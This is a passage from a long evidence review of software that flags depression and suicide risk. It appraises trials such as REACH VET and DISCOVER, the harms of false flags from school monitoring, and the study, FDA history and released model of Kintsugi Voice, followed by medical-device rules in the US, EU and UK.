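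The notes contain no assessment in nearly half of the cases where clinicians clicked to say they would assess the patient. Some clinicians may have done the assessment without recording it, and others may have clicked only to close the window.

The trial does not show whether any patient benefited. For the 30 days after the visits, the records contain no suicide attempts, no new suicidal thoughts and no psychiatric admissions or emergency visits in either group. Walsh and colleagues say the trial was too small to detect a change in attempts or deaths, and they ask for a bigger one.

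The model most likely overestimated risk greatly in these clinics. Its average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which implies that about 19 of the 561 patients would attempt suicide within 30 days, but no attempts were recorded. If the prediction were right, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 100 million. The alerts can't have prevented them all, because the group with the notice had none either and hardly anyone in it had an assessment. Attempts treated at other hospitals may be missing from the records, but probably not all 19. The underlying rate of recorded attempts is probably below 0.5%, a quarter of the threshold that triggered an alert.

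The trial is also a weak test of whether clinicians would tire of the alerts, because each clinician saw an average of about four interrupting alerts in six months. Clinicians might respond very differently to a tool that interrupted them four times a day.

### REACH VET and deaths by suicide

REACH VET requires more work from staff than an alert does. Clinicians review the veteran's treatment, contact them, and may write a safety plan, which sets out what the veteran will do and whom they will call in a crisis.

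A before-and-after comparison would make almost any such programme look effective. Veterans often enter the top 0.1% of risk after a suicide attempt or a hospital admission, because both raise the score. Many would improve over the following six months with no extra help, an effect called regression to the mean.

To allow for this, McCarthy and colleagues ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to identify the veterans it would have flagged. They also followed veterans just below the threshold in both periods. The study covered 173,313 people. The table shows how the share with a recorded suicide attempt changed from the six months before flagging to the six months after.

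| | 2014–2015, no programme | 2017–2018, programme running | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the threshold | −7 points | −10 points | −3 points |
| Just below it | −3 points | −4 points | −1 point |

Suicide attempts fell by 10 percentage points among flagged veterans, but they had fallen by 7 points without the programme. Another 1 point of the fall probably reflects other changes between the two periods, since it also appears among veterans who weren't flagged. That leaves a reduction of about 2 points.

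The paper's headline figure is 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6), after adjustment for age and sex. It's hard to see why adjustment would more than double the effect, because the groups' average ages were within about three years of each other and every group was at least 92% male, so the smaller, unadjusted figure seems safer. Both figures depend on the assumption that the gap between the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way in each period. When the team checked this, they found small departures from it for every outcome except appointments.

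By the same method, flagged veterans completed an average of 0.31 more outpatient appointments over six months and had 0.08 fewer psychiatric admissions. Among veterans without a recent safety plan, the programme raised the share who got one by 4 percentage points, or 8 after adjustment.

The first analysis found no effect on deaths, but it covered only six months and part of the group. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the analysis to 266,246 observations and up to two years. A hazard ratio below 1 would mean fewer suicides with the programme.

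| Time since flagging | Hazard ratio for suicide | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

Deaths from all causes did not change either. The programme may still prevent suicide, because the interval around the two-year estimate includes a reduction of almost a third. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% reduction over a year. Fewer than 41,000 veterans crossed the threshold in the 22 months that the first evaluation covered.

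They suggest that the programme may work less well for men or for people who use more lethal methods. Both groups are more common among people who die by suicide than among those who survive an attempt, which could explain why attempts fell but deaths did not. The fall in attempts may also have been smaller than reported, or partly a change in what staff recorded. McCarthy and colleagues argue that recording would bias the result the other way, since staff who watch a patient closely hear about more attempts. A randomised trial could have settled much of this, but the Veterans Health Administration launched the programme at all its facilities, which left no similar patients without it.

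### Telling people their result

The DISCOVER trial tested a minimal response to a positive screen, sending the person a message. Between January 2021 and January 2022, 4,878 adults in Germany completed the PHQ-9 online. The trial enrolled 1,178 who scored 10 or more and had no recent diagnosis of depression. One group did not receive their results. A second received a standard message with the result, advice to see a professional and information about treatment. A third received the same content tailored to their symptoms, preferences, insurance and place of residence.

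| | No feedback | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fall in PHQ-9 score after six months | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.9 to 4.0 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 3.2 to 4.3 |

Scores fell by 3.7 points in a group that received messages, and by almost as much in the group that received none (first column). Without that comparison, a developer could have advertised the 3.7-point fall as proof that the messages worked. The groups also did not differ in how many people sought help or started psychotherapy or antidepressants.

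The messages failed even though most people opened them. In *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, a later analysis of the same trial, Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025) report that 95% of people offered feedback opened it and 62% of those downloaded it. Treatment was also available, because German health insurance covers it. But 87% of participants in the analysis had already said they were, or might be, depressed. The message mostly confirmed what they suspected, and they had to find a therapist on their own.

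A passive sensing app can send such a message at almost no cost, but a developer who plans to do only that should expect little benefit unless a trial shows otherwise. A flag from a phone might surprise people more than the result of a questionnaire they have just filled in, but it is not clear that the surprise would help them.

#### Did the feedback do harm?

Interviewers phoned participants a few days after the screening, and 306 of the 820 they reached (37%) were false positives who did not meet the criteria for major depression. Critics of online screening fear that such people will end up with a diagnosis and treatment they don't need.

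Sikorski and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of each group were misdiagnosed and fewer than 9% mistreated. The denominators include people who really were depressed, who could not count as misdiagnosed. Of the 306 false positives, 35 (11%) later reported a diagnosis of depression or burnout, and 64 (21%) had started treatment. Some may have needed treatment for anxiety or another problem. The rates were about the same in people who got no feedback, so the feedback doesn't seem to have been the cause.

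Suicidal thoughts, however, had become more frequent after one month in 12.3% of people who got the standard message, 8.1% of those who got the tailored one and 6.4% of those who got none. The standard message was therefore followed by about six more such cases per 100 people than no message (relative risk 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 3.24).

This may well be a chance finding. The team planned the analysis after the trial and made 16 comparisons. If feedback had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance of at least one result this strong. The difference had mostly disappeared by six months, and nobody has a good explanation for why a standard message would do harm and a tailored one would not. Still, the main trial found no benefit that would justify even a small risk. Any trial of automated messages should measure suicidal thoughts in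 the first weeks. DISCOVER's safeguard is also worth copying. Everyone who reported such thoughts on more than half of days, whichever group they were in, saw a page urging them to get help.

### Trials in which passive sensing triggered care

A search found no completed randomised trial in which flags from passive sensing alone triggered care for depression or suicide risk, although several studies come close to this design.

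*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight randomised trials with 1,230 participants. Four, all Danish, collected phone data such as location, steps and calls alongside daily self-reports. A nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse. Three of the four studied bipolar disorder, and in two of those, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly worse with monitoring, though the difference could be due to chance.

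The fourth study, by Tonning and colleagues, followed 120 people after a hospital stay for depression. Monitoring did not reduce readmissions or symptoms, though monitored patients rated their recovery higher. Three patients found the monitoring stressful. Even if the patients had clearly benefited, it would have been hard to attribute this to the sensors, because the nurse also saw patients' own reports and the app included exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy.

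The closest match to an automatic flag comes from South Korea. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of a Smartphone App With a Wearable Activity Tracker*, gave patients with mood disorders a Fitbit and an app that scored the regularity of their heart rate, activity, sleep and light exposure from 0 to 100. If the average fell below 50, or below 60 for two days running, the patient received the text message "Recently, your life rhythm is irregular." Amin and colleagues reviewed nine long studies of depression, and this was the only one that gave participants any feedback.

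The paper reports that patients with the app had 97% fewer depressive episodes over a year than patients without it. That figure deserves very little weight:

- The researchers did not randomise patients, and the analysis compared 10 people with 33.
- The two groups averaged 35 and 23 years of age, and 80% of one had bipolar I disorder, compared with 36% of the other.
- The analysis left out anyone who wore the device less than 60% of the time, which probably removed people who were unwell or disliked the app.
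- Before adjustment for the differences between the groups, the reduction was 61%. An adjustment that turns 61% into 97% with only 10 treated patients is a sign of an unstable model.

Cho and colleagues also found that patients walked more and got more daylight in the three days after an alert. Since the app sent alerts after unusually bad days, some improvement would have followed anyway. A better test would be to send alerts after a random half of the bad days and compare what patients did next with and without an alert.

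Two larger trials could provide stronger evidence, though both concern bipolar disorder. *Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD)* (Mühlbauer, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a German trial of automatic feedback on early warning signs. The trial's registry entry, copied on trials.co, mentions GPS and movement sensors and an 18-month intervention. The search found no results from this trial.

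*The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Kyster and colleagues, 2023) describes a Danish trial in which both groups use smartphone monitoring but only one gets feedback from clinicians. This design separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of being monitored, which the earlier Danish trials could not do. A trial of this kind was still running when *Scoping review on the identification and evaluation of available digital applications* was published.

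### What a false flag can do to someone

The mildest harm is worry. A person who felt fine learns that software has flagged them as possibly depressed, and may start to read ordinary tiredness as a symptom. A phone call about the result can feel intrusive, especially if they had forgotten the app was running.

The harm can be much worse if nobody trained is available to respond. A flag at 2 a.m. may go to the police because they are the only service on duty. Officers at the door can frighten someone who was never at risk, and some people end up in hospital against their will.

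School software that scans pupils' writing shows how this happens. It reads text instead of sensing behaviour, but it also flags people who have not asked for help. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, used Gaggle to look for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers in pupils' school accounts. According to records the Associated Press obtained for a 2025 investigation, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

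A PPV of about a third is very high for suicide prediction. But these flags covered many problems besides suicide, and the count depends on how officials judged each case. It also leaves out any pupils in danger whom the software missed.

The harm from false alerts depends as much on the response to them as on their number. The same investigation reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. The hospitalisations were made under a state law that lets police take a person for psychiatric examination. Some of those children may have been in real danger, but the figures don't show how many. For a child who was not, being hospitalised was far more harmful than a phone call would have been.

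A flag that stays in a medical record can also mislead later doctors, who may see "elevated suicide risk" but never learn that a nurse phoned the next day and found nothing wrong. A clinic can limit this by recording the outcome beside the flag and giving the flag an expiry date. Schools have the same problem with pupils' files.

False alarms also harm people who are ill, because staff who see too many flags stop looking at them. Walsh and colleagues cite evidence of this from other hospital alerts, and note that clinicians prefer quiet notices even though they know they may miss them. A clinic can watch for this problem by tracking how often and how quickly staff respond to flags. If they respond less often or more slowly, that is a reason to raise the threshold or pause the tool.

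### Using scores to decide who gets help

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE, the body that sets clinical guidance for England, tells clinicians not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment or sent home. It tells them to assess each person's needs and safety instead. Spittal and colleagues give cognitive behavioural therapy as an example of a treatment that helps people who have harmed themselves and does not require sorting them into high and low risk first.

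Supporters of scores usually have in mind services that can't contact every patient, such as primary care practices. Walsh and colleagues argue that their model was practical because it limited the extra work to 8% of visits.

NICE's advice is strongest where a low score would deny someone care, and weaker where a score only adds a phone call for people who would otherwise get nothing. Even then, a nurse who spends the morning on flagged patients has less time for the others, so the score still rations care to some degree. The argument for scores also depends on the flagged patients being the ones who need attention. The Vanderbilt trial can't confirm that, because nobody assessed the other 92% of visits and no suicide attempts appeared in the flagged group.

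#### Asking everyone instead

The obvious alternative is to ask every patient a few questions. Parkland Health, a large health system in Dallas that serves many uninsured people, began doing this in February 2015. Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) reports that Childs and colleagues compared the five years before and after the change, covering 5.2 million visits and hospital stays.

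| Encounters in which staff identified suicide risk | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| All settings | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Outpatient clinics | 0.04% | 1.6% |

In outpatient clinics, staff had identified risk in one in 2,500 encounters, and this rose to about one in 60. The largest relative increases were among older adults, Black patients, people who were divorced, separated or widowed, and people who paid for their own care or relied on charity. The rate stayed below 1% among Spanish-speaking patients, which could mean that the questions, or the way staff asked them, worked less well in Spanish.

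Some of the rise would have happened without the new questions. Patients who attended often could be counted many times, and another psychiatric facility in the area closed in 2018, which sent more psychiatric patients to Parkland. Neither is likely to explain the fortyfold rise seen in outpatient clinics.

Parkland's results show that a busy system with little money can ask every patient about suicide, but not that asking saves lives. The summary in Psychiatric News doesn't report attempts or deaths, or how many of the newly identified patients were false positives. Childs and colleagues say the cost of following them up still needs study. The evidence that universal questioning helps patients is therefore no better than the evidence that risk scores do.

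Official advice reflects this. In 2023 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening adults for depression but found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening them for suicide risk. Spittal and colleagues correctly say that the task force does not recommend screening for suicide risk, although Walsh and colleagues say it does for adults in primary care.

Asking patients questions has one large advantage over passive sensing, because a patient who answers yes is already talking to someone who can help. But questions miss people who falsely answer no. A score could be most useful for those people, and Walsh and colleagues cite research in which a model combined with face-to-face questions predicted risk better than either did alone.

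A fair trial would give every clinic the same number of follow-up calls and randomly assign clinics to choose whom to phone by score, by patients' answers or by both. If the people called had a 5% yearly risk of an attempt, detecting a 17% relative difference in that risk between two of these methods would take about 13,000 people called in each group. A large health system could run a trial that big.

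## Reviewing one tool from published study to regulator: Kintsugi Voice

Kintsugi Voice was software that analysed how a person spoke and flagged possible depression. Its developer, the Californian startup Kintsugi, published a large study, spent about four years preparing an application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and closed in February 2026. Outsiders can check much of the company's case for the tool using public evidence.

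The main study, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025), recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and Craigslist and paid them $5 each. Participants completed the PHQ-9 and then spoke in English for at least 25 seconds in answer to "How was your day?", using their own phone or computer. The reference standard was a self-reported PHQ-9 score of 10 or more.

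| Stage | People |
|---|---:|
| Enrolled | 85,530 |
| Excluded for failing an entry criterion | 64,058 |
| Excluded for invalid audio | 6,574 |
| Analysed | 14,898 |
| Used for training | 10,442 |
| Used for validation | 4,456 |
| Given a yes-or-no result in validation | 3,536 |

The model gave each recording a score from 0 to 1. The tool flagged people who scored above 0.5631, did not flag those below 0.4449, and recommended further evaluation for the 920 people in between.

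Among the 3,536 people with a result, sensitivity was 71.3% (95% confidence interval 69.0% to 73.5%), specificity was 73.5% (71.5% to 75.5%) and PPV was 69.3%. The intervals are narrow because the study was far larger than most in this field. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it.

### The claim and the evidence for it

The study supports the narrow claim that the tool can help identify English-speaking adults, recruited online, who would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The company intended a different use. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, slides prepared for a 2025 FDA meeting, Kintsugi's founder, Chang, describes software that runs in the background of a telehealth call and calls it "invisible to the patient" and "language-agnostic".

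Mazur and colleagues did not test the tool on clinical calls or in other languages. A patient waiting to hear test results may sound different from someone describing their day in a phone recording. Patients also can't refuse the analysis if they don't know about it.

The study did not include external validation. The team divided the recordings so that the training and validation sets had similar people and similar recording lengths. Both sets came from the same advertisements, the same prompt and the same 18 months, so the results provide little evidence of how the tool would perform in a clinic.

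The same person is unlikely to appear in both the training and test data, because the team removed duplicate surveys and each adult contributed one recording. Some people could have signed up twice with different email addresses without being detected, but probably too few to affect the results.

### People with no result

The study analysed only 17% of the people who enrolled. Most of the exclusions are probably harmless, since an online survey that pays $5 attracts duplicate and fraudulent entries. It is more of a concern that 31% of the 21,472 people who met the entry criteria had recordings the team couldn't use. In a clinic, they would get no result, and the paper doesn't report whether they were more depressed than the rest.

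The 920 people in the uncertain band also don't count towards the accuracy figures. The paper doesn't report how many of them were cases. If the share was the same as among people with a result, about 46%, the figures for everyone with usable audio would be:

| People in the band | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left out, as published | 71% | 74% |
| Counted as not flagged | 57% | 79% |
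| Counted as flagged | 77% | 58% |

The paper gives no AUC, but these figures fit an AUC of about 0.75 if the scores follow bell curves. The next table shows how much a wider band would raise such a tool's published accuracy if the thresholds keep sensitivity and specificity equal.

| Share of people given no result | Sensitivity and specificity among the rest |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 68% |
| 21% | 72% |
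| 35% | 75% |
| 50% | 78% |

### The flags in an ordinary population

Just over 45% of participants were cases, partly because people with depression may be more eager to join a study about it. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the PPV, and they cite a US prevalence of 8.6% for major depressive episodes. At that prevalence, Bayes' rule gives a PPV of about 20%. Among 1,000 people given a result, the tool would correctly flag 61, wrongly flag 242 and miss 25.

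Even a PPV of 20% may be too high, because 8.6% is the prevalence of depressive episodes, while the tool's accuracy was measured against PHQ-9 scores. If the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% against an interview, as in the pooled analysis cited earlier, and its errors are independent of the tool's, the tool's sensitivity against the interview would be about 65%, its specificity about 67% and its PPV about 15%. In a clinic where 20% of patients score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, however, 40% of the patients flagged would have such a score.

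The obvious alternative is to give everyone the PHQ-9. Suppose 1,000 patients provide usable recordings and 86 of them would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. If the clinic gave the questionnaire only to patients whose result from the tool was positive or uncertain, it would need about 450 questionnaires and find 66 of the 86. It would give out about 550 fewer questionnaires and miss 20 people. That could be worthwhile if the clinic can't ask everyone, but patients can complete the PHQ-9 in the waiting room.

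### How the team chose the thresholds

Mazur and colleagues say they set the thresholds to minimise false positives and false negatives. They don't say how bad each kind of error is, though they suggest that future work might aim for higher sensitivity.

Net benefit shows which clinics the published thresholds would suit. At a prevalence of 8.6%, the tool does better than flagging no one only if p, the risk at which a flag starts to do more good than harm, is below 20%. It does better than flagging everyone only if p is above 3.5%. The tool therefore suits clinics that would accept between about four and 28 false positives to find one more case. If a flag leads only to a questionnaire, many clinics would accept more than 28, and they would do better to give the questionnaire to everyone.

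It's unclear which data the team used to set the thresholds. The main text describes only the training and validation sets. According to a figure caption, the team used these to train, tune and evaluate the model, but the caption doesn't mention a separate tuning set. If the thresholds came from the validation set, the published accuracy is too high, though probably by no more than a percentage point, because that set contained about 2,000 cases. The bias could be larger if the team also used the validation set to choose among many models. A reviewer should ask when the team fixed the thresholds and how many models it had tried by then.

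### Errors in women, men and older people

The tool missed 41% of the men who were cases and 26% of the women.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% | 2.4 |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% | 3.7 |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% | 2.5 |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% | 4.8 |

Mazur and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too few men, who made up 27% of the training data. But the tool was also much less likely to flag men who were not cases, so it separated cases from non-cases about as well in men as in women. Men's scores were lower overall, as in the earlier example of office and warehouse workers. One possible reason, mentioned in the paper, is that a model can learn to associate deeper voices with less depression because fewer men are depressed.

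A lower threshold for men might therefore help more than retraining. The same pattern appears in people aged 60 and over, though sensitivity in that group is uncertain (54% to 72%). Sensitivity in men is just below the range for other depression questionnaires, which starts at 60% in Mazur and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as within the range.

Among racial and ethnic groups, sensitivity ranged from 67% in Asian and Pacific Islander participants to 80% in Hispanic participants, with overlapping confidence intervals. The validation set included only about 58 Native American participants, and the paper does not report accuracy for them separately.

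### The clinical-interview studies

The company knew that agreement with a questionnaire would not be enough, so it registered three studies that used the SCID, a semi-structured diagnostic interview, as the reference standard. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study* describes the first, which enrolled 132 people in California and aimed for equal numbers with and without depression or anxiety. The model analysed audio from the diagnostic interview. People answering questions about hopelessness may sound more depressed than they would on an ordinary call, so good results would not have established how the tool performs in use. A second pilot planned to include up to 500 people across the United States, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study*.

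The main test was the pivotal study, which was meant to support the FDA application. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* gives a target of up to 1,000 adults aged 22 or over. The design was much better than the 2025 paper's, but the entry criteria were narrower than the tool's intended use. Participants had to report some disruption to their daily activities, such as missed appointments or trouble concentrating. The study excluded people who had ever had a stroke or smoked heavily, and both groups have high rates of depression. A clinic would have needed separate evidence before using the tool on either group.

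Neither Chang's slides nor the registry copies give the pivotal study's results. The slides call the tool "validated" in that study, but nobody outside the company can check that claim without the number of cases, the sensitivity and the specificity.

None of these studies tested whether flagging helped anyone. The slides describe a 19-fold return on investment at one behavioural-health company, but they don't mention a comparison group.

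### Did Kintsugi ever apply?

Most new medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. No equivalent device existed for detecting depression from the voice, so Kintsugi planned to use De Novo, a route for new types of device with low or moderate risk. If the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device category with its own requirements, and later developers can use 510(k) for similar devices.

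Accounts of what happened next conflict. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, the letter announcing the closure, Chang says the company "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance". A reader could easily take this to mean that the FDA had cleared the tool. Chang's slides mention a study "in its FDA De Novo submission", which sounds as if the company had already applied. News reports say the company failed to get clearance, which could suggest that the FDA refused it.

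The best evidence is that Kintsugi never filed the application, so the FDA neither cleared nor refused the tool. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), which the committee's chair signed, records that Chang spoke on 6 November 2025 of an "upcoming" De Novo submission. The timeline in the slides lists only meetings held before a submission. Hart, who interviewed Chang, reports in *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that the money ran out while the company was waiting for its final submission. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by a regulatory consultancy, says that Kintsugi never got to file.

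A government shutdown contributed to the delay. Kirsh (2025), in *FDA halts new device submissions during government shutdown*, reports that the agency stopped accepting new submissions that required a fee, which include De Novo requests. The shutdown ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* gives 31 October as the date for finishing the main data collection. The company could hardly have filed a complete application much before then, so the shutdown probably delayed the filing by weeks rather than months. The company closed on 11 February 2026, according to AI Directory.

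### The company's complaint and the regulator's reasons

Chang's main complaint was about time and money. The slides list four meetings with the FDA, one a year from 2022 to 2025, each lasting an hour:

| Year | Subjects |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Whether De Novo was the right route, and the reference standard |
| 2023 | Intended use, the reference standard, pilot results and the design of the pivotal study |
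| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity, the analysis plan and how to settle disputed diagnoses |
| 2025 | Studies of clinical usefulness, precision and how people use the tool |

Nico reports in *4 Years in Limbo* that the company had spent more than $16 million on the process and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. Four hours of formal meetings in four years seems very little for a new type of device, but the slides don't show how much of each gap was due to the FDA and how much to the company running its pilots.

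Chang told Hart that the company had to spend a lot of time teaching the regulator about AI. The FDA already had experience with AI, having authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by then, but few of them concerned mental health. Hart adds that the process suits devices that stay the same after approval, while AI developers want to keep improving their models. The FDA partly addresses this by letting a developer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the developer will test them, and then make those changes without a new application.

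The FDA has not published its account of its meetings with Kintsugi, but it has explained its general reasons. In the slides *FDA Perspective*, Gupta (2025), who leads the agency's neurological diagnostics team, says a study should match the device's intended use, define an appropriate way to establish the true diagnosis, and consider how clinicians will interpret the result alongside other information. The risks include misdiagnosis, wrong treatment and failure to notice a crisis. These demands are reasonable for Kintsugi Voice, because its published study tested the tool on people who answered an online prompt and compared its results with their questionnaire scores.

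#### Was the accuracy target too strict?

One of Chang's slides suggests that the FDA wanted the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 75% for both sensitivity and specificity. Chang argues on the slide that even a perfect model could barely meet this, citing a kappa of 0.28 for the SCID-5. Kappa measures how well two assessments agree, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

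The slide is very brief, but the reasoning seems to be as follows. If two clinicians assess the same people and reach a kappa of only 0.28, each must often be wrong. With equal numbers of cases and non-cases and independent errors, each clinician would be right about 76% of the time, so a perfect tool would agree with either clinician only that often.

The logic is sound, but the 0.28 looks like the wrong figure. It matches the kappa for major depression in the field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. Clinicians in those trials diagnosed patients without a structured interview, whereas the SCID is a structured interview meant to make diagnoses more consistent. With a kappa of 0.7, a perfect tool could reach about 92%.

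The target would still have been difficult for this tool to meet. In a study with 300 cases given a result, sensitivity would have to be about 80% for the interval to stay above 75%. The earlier version had a sensitivity of 71% against the questionnaire it was trained to predict.

According to the same slide, a tool that gives no result for 35% of people would still be a 15-fold improvement, because it would give results for the other 65% and fewer than 4% of primary care visits now include screening. This calculation counts wrong results as successful screenings and assumes the tool runs at every visit. With the 2019 screening rate of 9.1% reported by the US federal health-targets office, the increase would be about sevenfold. As the table of band widths shows, a tool with an AUC of 0.75 can reach 75% sensitivity and specificity if it gives no result for 35% of people.

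#### What outsiders wanted from the FDA

The November 2025 committee considered generative AI and did not review Kintsugi's tool. Chang was one of 16 speakers or teams in the public hearing. Others at the hearing thought the FDA asked for too little. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called for randomised trials in De Novo applications. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned that companies may use an FDA authorisation to defend themselves when someone is harmed.

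Innolitics proposes a smaller study before approval and much more monitoring afterwards, so that companies don't run out of money before they reach the market. It has a commercial interest because it sells advice to such companies, but monitoring would catch problems that a single study can't, such as drift. The drawback is that patients would be using a tool whose accuracy was still uncertain. For a tool like Kintsugi Voice, a compromise would be to require a completed interview study before approval and a trial of patient outcomes soon afterwards.

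Authorisation might not have saved the company in any case. Pear Therapeutics had three authorised digital treatments when it filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

### The model Kintsugi gave away

When it closed, Kintsugi released a newer model that anyone can download. *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, by Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, describes the system, which estimates the severity of depression and anxiety. They built it on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, using about 863 hours of speech from some 35,000 people. The reference standards were again questionnaires, some self-reported and some given by clinicians. The model works only in English, preferably with at least 30 seconds of speech.

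The description calls the model "clinical-grade" and cites the 2025 paper on its predecessor. But the two are different models with different training data, so the paper's 71.3% and 73.5% don't apply to the new one. The description gives no sensitivity or specificity for the new model.

The recordings are private, so Kintsugi instead published the model's scores for a validation set and a test set, along with the questionnaire results and demographic data. This is more useful than what most developers provide. Anyone can choose a threshold on the validation set and then check it on the test set, which is the right order. They can also compare errors in men and women, or see how the results change with a different questionnaire cut-off.

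The accompanying code excludes uncertain results when calculating sensitivity and specificity, as the 2025 study did. One example allows the tool to give no result for up to 20% of people, and another allows 35%. Users should therefore also calculate both measures with everyone included.

The default thresholds need attention too. Kintsugi chose them to maximise macro-F1 on the validation set, which takes no account of how harmful each error is or how common depression will be where the tool is used. The defaults sort people into three levels:

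| Model score | Label | PHQ-9 range it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6699 or below | No depression | 9 or below |
| Above −0.6699, up to −0.2908 | Mild to moderate depression | 10 to 14 |
| Above −0.2908 | Severe depression | 15 or above |

A clinic that installs the model unchanged would tell people they have "no depression" based on thresholds that nobody chose for its patients.

The stated uses include clinical decision support and continuous monitoring. The 2025 study can't support monitoring, because it recorded each person only once.

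Hart suggests that employers or insurers could use the model to screen people outside healthcare. Chang replied that underuse is the more realistic risk, because the organisations most tempted to misuse it face the highest barriers. Those barriers are mostly legal, since running the model takes only a few lines of code.

### When such software is a medical device

In the United States, what matters most is what the developer says the software is for. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The same voice score can therefore fall under different rules depending on the claim. These invented claims show roughly where the line falls:

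| Claim | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|
| "See how your sleep and activity change from week to week" | General wellness product |
| "Notice when your voice sounds tense and take a break" | Probably general wellness |
| "Alerts your doctor to signs of depression" | Medical device |
| "Diagnoses depression and starts treatment, with no doctor needed" | Medical device with much higher risk |

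The FDA's general wellness policy, reissued in January 2026, covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. The agency does not expect their developers to apply for authorisation. The 2026 version allows some products to suggest that a user see a professional, as long as the message does not name a disease or describe the reading as abnormal. A message that says "you may be depressed" would put an app outside the policy. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not help much if the rest of the product is plainly about detecting depression.

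The rules for clinical decision support also exempt some software for clinicians, but not software that analyses a pattern or signal from a sensor. Exempt software must also let the clinician review the basis for each recommendation. A tool that turns a voice recording or raw movement data into a depression score would probably fail both tests. A model that uses only diagnoses and past visits has a better chance of qualifying, if it shows the clinician why it flagged the patient.

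These boundaries give developers a reason to weaken their claims rather than strengthen their evidence. Leavitt Partners' *Digital Mental Health Technologies Gaps and Opportunities in Current US Regulatory Authorities* (2024) reports that some companies design products for the grey area to avoid the cost of FDA review. Innolitics thinks Kintsugi might have survived if it had done the same, but patients would have had a depression detector labelled as a wellness product, with no interview study behind it.

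The FDA already has categories for software that helps to assess attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and to diagnose autism in children, but it has none for detecting depression from the voice. The committee thought that software which diagnoses people without an existing diagnosis, and without a clinician, would need to agree closely with clinicians' diagnoses, undergo extensive randomised trials, and stop or call for help when its result is uncertain. The committee's advice is not binding. According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), the FDA had published no follow-up to the meeting by 29 September 2026.

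#### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law also starts from the intended purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, and the class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must review the quality system and the technical evidence before the product can carry a CE mark. The developer also needs a clinical evaluation and a plan for collecting evidence after release.

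The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need this review as high-risk, which adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those requirements and simplifying the device rules, so developers need to check which version is in force. The AI Act also bans software that infers people's emotions from their voice at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It is less clear whether depression counts as an emotion under that ban.

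Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU rules. Developers have to register a device with the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, and show that it meets the requirements for its class. Some software falls into class I, where the developer declares compliance without an outside review. Software that allows direct diagnosis is usually in a higher class and needs an outside review. A depression screening aid could be in class I or a higher class, depending on its stated purpose and how much the clinician relies on it. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required developers to monitor devices after release and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules.

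Anyone who builds Kintsugi's free model into a product for detecting depression is responsible for meeting these requirements. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open-source releases often lack the detailed records of training, validation and safety testing that regulators expect. He thinks companies are more likely to use the model as a starting point and add their own data and validation.
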